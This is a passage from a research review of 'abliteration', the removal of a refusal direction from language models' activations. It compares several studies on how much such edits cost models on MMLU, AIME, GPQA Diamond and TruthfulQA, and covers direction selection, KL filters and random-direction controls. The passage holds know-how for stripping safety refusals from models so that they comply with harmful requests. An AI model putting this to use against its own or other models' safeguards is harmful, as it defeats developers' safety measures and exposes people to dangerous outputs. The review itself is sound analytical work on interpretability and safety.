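Joad and colleagues explain their results by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to a style or subject. If so, editing one direction can suppress many refusals by disrupting the core, which would help explain why the original edits worked without removing everything related to refusal. But they did not test knowledge or reasoning. Their reported "accuracy" is the proportion of requests that a model correctly refused or answered.

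Removing every kind of refusal could also make a model less reliable, even if its mathematical ability were unaffected. It would presumably make up answers to incomplete or impossible requests instead of declining them.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish the judgement that a request is harmful from the decision to refuse it. They found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and one for refusal at the end of the full prompt, after the markup that follows the request.

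*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether the two directions do different jobs by giving models a harmless request and asking whether it could cause harm. Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering with the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", which the researchers interpret as an unchanged judgement. This second result is less convincing, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. In a discussion of the paper, a reader questioned what "refusal" means in this test. One of the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context.

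If models judge harm separately from refusal, they could stop refusing without losing their understanding of what is dangerous. In support of this, Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed their internal judgement of harm. Ablation might be less selective than this training, though, since a difference-in-means direction could include some of the harmfulness direction. The results Zhao and colleagues summarise concern refusals, judgements of harm and the detection of unsafe requests, not scores in mathematics or general knowledge.

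## Do newer models, and reasoning models above all, lose more?

Newer models lose about as little as older ones did on short multiple-choice tests, but reasoning models lost much more on long, difficult problems. The study that found this larger loss differed from the original study in its models, its tests and how it chose the direction, so the cause is hard to isolate.

### Losses in four reasoning models

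In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (the lead author of the original study) tested four open models. Two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B learned to reason from the outputs of larger models. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

For each model, the researchers computed one refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations across the whole chain of thought. They ran capability benchmarks only for the chain-of-thought direction, using AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini.

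Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% relative to the unmodified model. By the same measure, the average MMLU loss in the original study was only about 1%. Qwen 7B's 13% loss on GSM8K was exceptional in that study but is within the typical range here.

The size of these losses in percentage points depends on the model's original score. For a model that solves 12 of the 30 AIME problems, or 40%, a relative loss of 5% is 2 points, or about half a problem, and a relative loss of 30% is 12 points, or between three and four problems. With one attempt per problem, even the larger loss could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 9 points. GPQA Diamond is more informative because it has 198 questions. For a model that starts at 50%, a relative loss of 30% is 15 points, which is about three standard errors of the difference between two independent scores, while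 a relative loss of 5% is about half a standard error.

The losses as a group are probably real, though. If each score were as likely to rise as to fall, ten or more of the 12 would fall only about 2% of the time. But noise must account for some of the spread between 5% and 30%, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for a particular model.

### Unfinished answers

Some of the loss could come from answers that the models never finished. A reasoning model can hit its token limit before it reaches a conclusion, and it then gets no marks for the question. The researchers measured how often this happened on 24 harmful prompts that all four models had originally refused. The table gives the percentage of unfinished generations:

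| Model | Original | End-of-prompt direction removed | Chain-of-thought direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.4 | 39.9 | 4.1 |

Removing the chain-of-thought direction raised the rate in every model. Removing the end-of-prompt direction slightly lowered it in two models, although the paper says that the rate rose in all of them. Most chains of thought stayed coherent. The main exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose reasoning sometimes became gibberish or looped endlessly.

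Removing the chain-of-thought direction, the one used for the benchmarks, raised the rate of unfinished answers to harmful requests by only 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. If the rates were similar on benchmark questions, unfinished answers would explain a relative loss of only about 2%, and wrong answers would have to explain the rest. But the rates may differ, because an AIME problem probably takes much more reasoning than a harmful request, which gives the model more chances to get stuck or run out of tokens.

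The researchers did not run the benchmarks on GPT-OSS-20B with its end-of-prompt direction removed. If the share of unfinished answers on AIME also rose from 2.4% to 39.9%, that alone would lower the model's score by about 38% in relative terms, assuming that easy and hard problems were equally likely to go unfinished.

More complete removal of refusal doesn't consistently do more damage. It might explain the damage to GPT-OSS-20B, since the answers that model did finish after this edit complied very fully. But in both DeepSeek Qwen 7B and Qwen3-8B, removing the end-of-prompt direction suppressed more refusal than removing the chain-of-thought direction and left fewer answers unfinished.

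### Are refusal and reasoning entangled?

The researchers interpret the benchmark losses as a sign that refusal and general capability are partly entangled. This could mean that the directions they removed overlap with something reasoning needs, or that nobody can remove refusal from these models without harming their reasoning. The results cannot support the second, stronger claim, because they cover only one direction per model. Another direction might do less damage, as happened with Llama 3 8B on MMLU.

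An overlap is plausible because each direction was the difference between average activations in reasoning that led to a refusal and in reasoning that led to an answer. A model that is about to refuse probably spends much of its chain of thought on whether the request is acceptable, while a model that is about to answer works out what to write. The direction may therefore partly reflect the difference between judging a request and solving a problem. If so, removing it could disrupt problem-solving in general. The end-of-prompt directions were not very similar to these, so removing them could affect reasoning quite differently.

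Harder tests could also produce larger losses without any special link between refusal and reasoning, because small errors compound over a long solution. Suppose ablation lowers the reliability of each step from 100% to 99.9%. The model would then complete 99% of 10-step solutions but only 74% of 300-step solutions. At this error rate, losses of 5% to 30% correspond to solutions of about 50 to 360 steps. The same slight damage could have occurred in the 13 models in the original study without showing up in any of their benchmark scores.

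*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* also removed a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B, which allows a rough comparison between short and long tasks. The model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 69.4 to 70.1. In the study that used reasoning benchmarks, only two of the 12 scores did not fall, so at least one of Qwen3-8B's three must have fallen. The model can apparently keep its MMLU score and still do worse on harder problems. However, the two studies removed different directions, so the difficulty of the tests may not be the only reason for the difference.

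### Could a better choice of direction have prevented the losses?

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi chose the directions that best suppressed refusal while keeping a high proportion of outputs coherent and complete. Their stated rule has no limit on KL divergence, unlike the filter in the original study. A direction could therefore pass even if removing it substantially changed the model's answers to harmless questions.

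Poor editing can cause large capability losses even in models that are not built for long reasoning. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that GSM8K scores changed by +1.5 to −18.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the implementation. The 18.8-point drop is a relative loss of 26.5%, close to the top of the range for the four reasoning models.

A KL limit might not have prevented the losses, though. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* tested models with reasoning switched off and found that most lost little capability, but that capping first-token KL divergence did not limit the losses. A direction can also exceed the usual KL limit of 0.1 with little effect on MMLU scores. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, the directions for two Gemma 3 models had KL divergences of about 1.8 and 0.7 on harmless prompts, but the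 models' MMLU scores changed by only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

### What a random direction can show

Removing a random direction would help test the entanglement explanation. If it lowered AIME scores as much as removing the refusal direction did, the losses would show that long reasoning is fragile, not that it is entangled with refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* does not report this control.

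*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* does include a comparison with removing a random direction, but only for shorter tasks. For most of the six models, removing the refusal direction lowered MMLU scores hardly more than removing a random one. The largest difference was about two points, in Qwen3-32B. The models had only four tokens in which to answer, so they could not write out any reasoning. The result suggests that quick recall of knowledge suffers little, but it provides very little evidence about mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens.

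Another experiment in the same paper shows why the random-direction control matters. The researchers forced models to begin a harmful reply, let them continue it, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. Llama 3.1 8B said yes 27.6 percentage points more often about replies it had written freely than about forced ones. Removing the refusal direction closed this gap almost completely, but removing a random direction also narrowed it, to an average of 10.9 points over ten directions.

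Removing a random direction changed the same model's MMLU score by only 0.2 points. An edit can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably while barely changing its MMLU score, and some of the change in behaviour may be unrelated to refusal. The losses on AIME and GPQA Diamond could also be partly unrelated to refusal.

### Does careful editing reduce the loss?

A blogger tested in 2026 whether careless editing explains the losses in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The blogger first tested an abliterated version with more than 200,000 downloads, whose publisher calls the edit crude. It scored 83.8% on MMLU, compared with 84.4% for the original, a difference small enough to be chance. The drop on the MC2 version of TruthfulQA was much larger, from 58.3% to 51.4%.

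The blogger bet that careless editing caused about three quarters of the TruthfulQA loss, then repeated the edit with the selection procedure from the original study, including its KL filter. When the blogger ran all three versions under the same conditions, the downloaded model lost 7.0 points and the carefully edited one lost 6.2, a much smaller difference than the blogger had bet on. The carefully edited model refused none of 39 test prompts, while the downloaded model refused seven and the original model 35, so leftover refusal doesn't explain the careful edit's slightly higher score.

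The blogger's test compared only two directions, both obtained by difference-in-means, so it does not establish the blogger's conclusion that about 88% of the loss was intrinsic to abliteration. The blogger did not try an optimised direction, and in older models such directions reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average. The careful edit's 0.9-point advantage could also be chance on a test of this size.

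Still, the test is decent evidence that the original study's selection procedure does little to protect TruthfulQA scores. The KL filter checks a model's replies to clearly harmless prompts, but many TruthfulQA questions are about topics closer to those models refuse to discuss. The blogger did not test the careful edit on MMLU or any long reasoning task, where the filter might help more.

These losses are larger than any TruthfulQA loss in the original study, but they do not show that newer models are more vulnerable. Gemma 2 9B, which Google released in 2024, lost 8.3 points when Wollschläger and colleagues removed its difference-in-means direction.

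### Changed disposition or lost ability?

A model can do worse on a test without losing any ability if it now tends to choose different answers when the evidence is inconclusive. This probably explains much of the fall in TruthfulQA scores in the original study.

Fafuła's stock-market experiment comes closer to measuring disposition alone, because none of the four models had any skill at the task. The models also never refused the task in 21,600 decisions.

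The abliterated models' greater optimism is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the increase is 8.5 to 16.0 percentage points for the Gemma model and 5.0 to 9.7 for the Qwen model, after accounting for correlation between decisions made in the same week. A rising market cannot explain the increase, because the original and abliterated models were given the same material, and the abliterated ones were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell.

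The Qwen model's choice of bet length also changed, though this has no obvious connection to refusal. Each model had to choose whether its bet covered one, two or four weeks. The original Qwen model chose one week about 95% of the time, and the abliterated version about 55% of the time.

Both edited models still followed instructions well. Every answer was in the required format, and the edited Qwen model did as well as the original on all the checks Fafuła reports. The edited Gemma model did slightly worse on one check. When asked what would change its decision, it named a concrete price or level 85% of the time, down from 95% before the edit. These results make a general collapse in ability unlikely, but the checks would not detect a small loss in reasoning.

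The experiment also had no random-direction control, and the supplier of the edited models has not fully published its procedure. The changes are side effects of the edits, but they may not all come from removing the refusal direction.

The abliterated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the model's first full run and repeated it with the correct template. A researcher who missed the fault could easily have attributed the template's effects to abliteration. Any comparison that uses ready-made edited models carries the same risk.

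Disposition and ability may be harder to separate in reasoning models. Fafuła asked each model to criticise its own decision and counted words that expressed uncertainty. Both edited models used fewer, and the Qwen model's rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words. This finding is tentative because Fafuła finalised the list of words only after the run.

The Qwen model in this experiment does not write a chain of thought before it answers. If a reasoning model showed the same drop in self-doubt, it might check its work less often and correct fewer mistakes. Its AIME score would then fall even if it were no more likely to make a mistake at each step.
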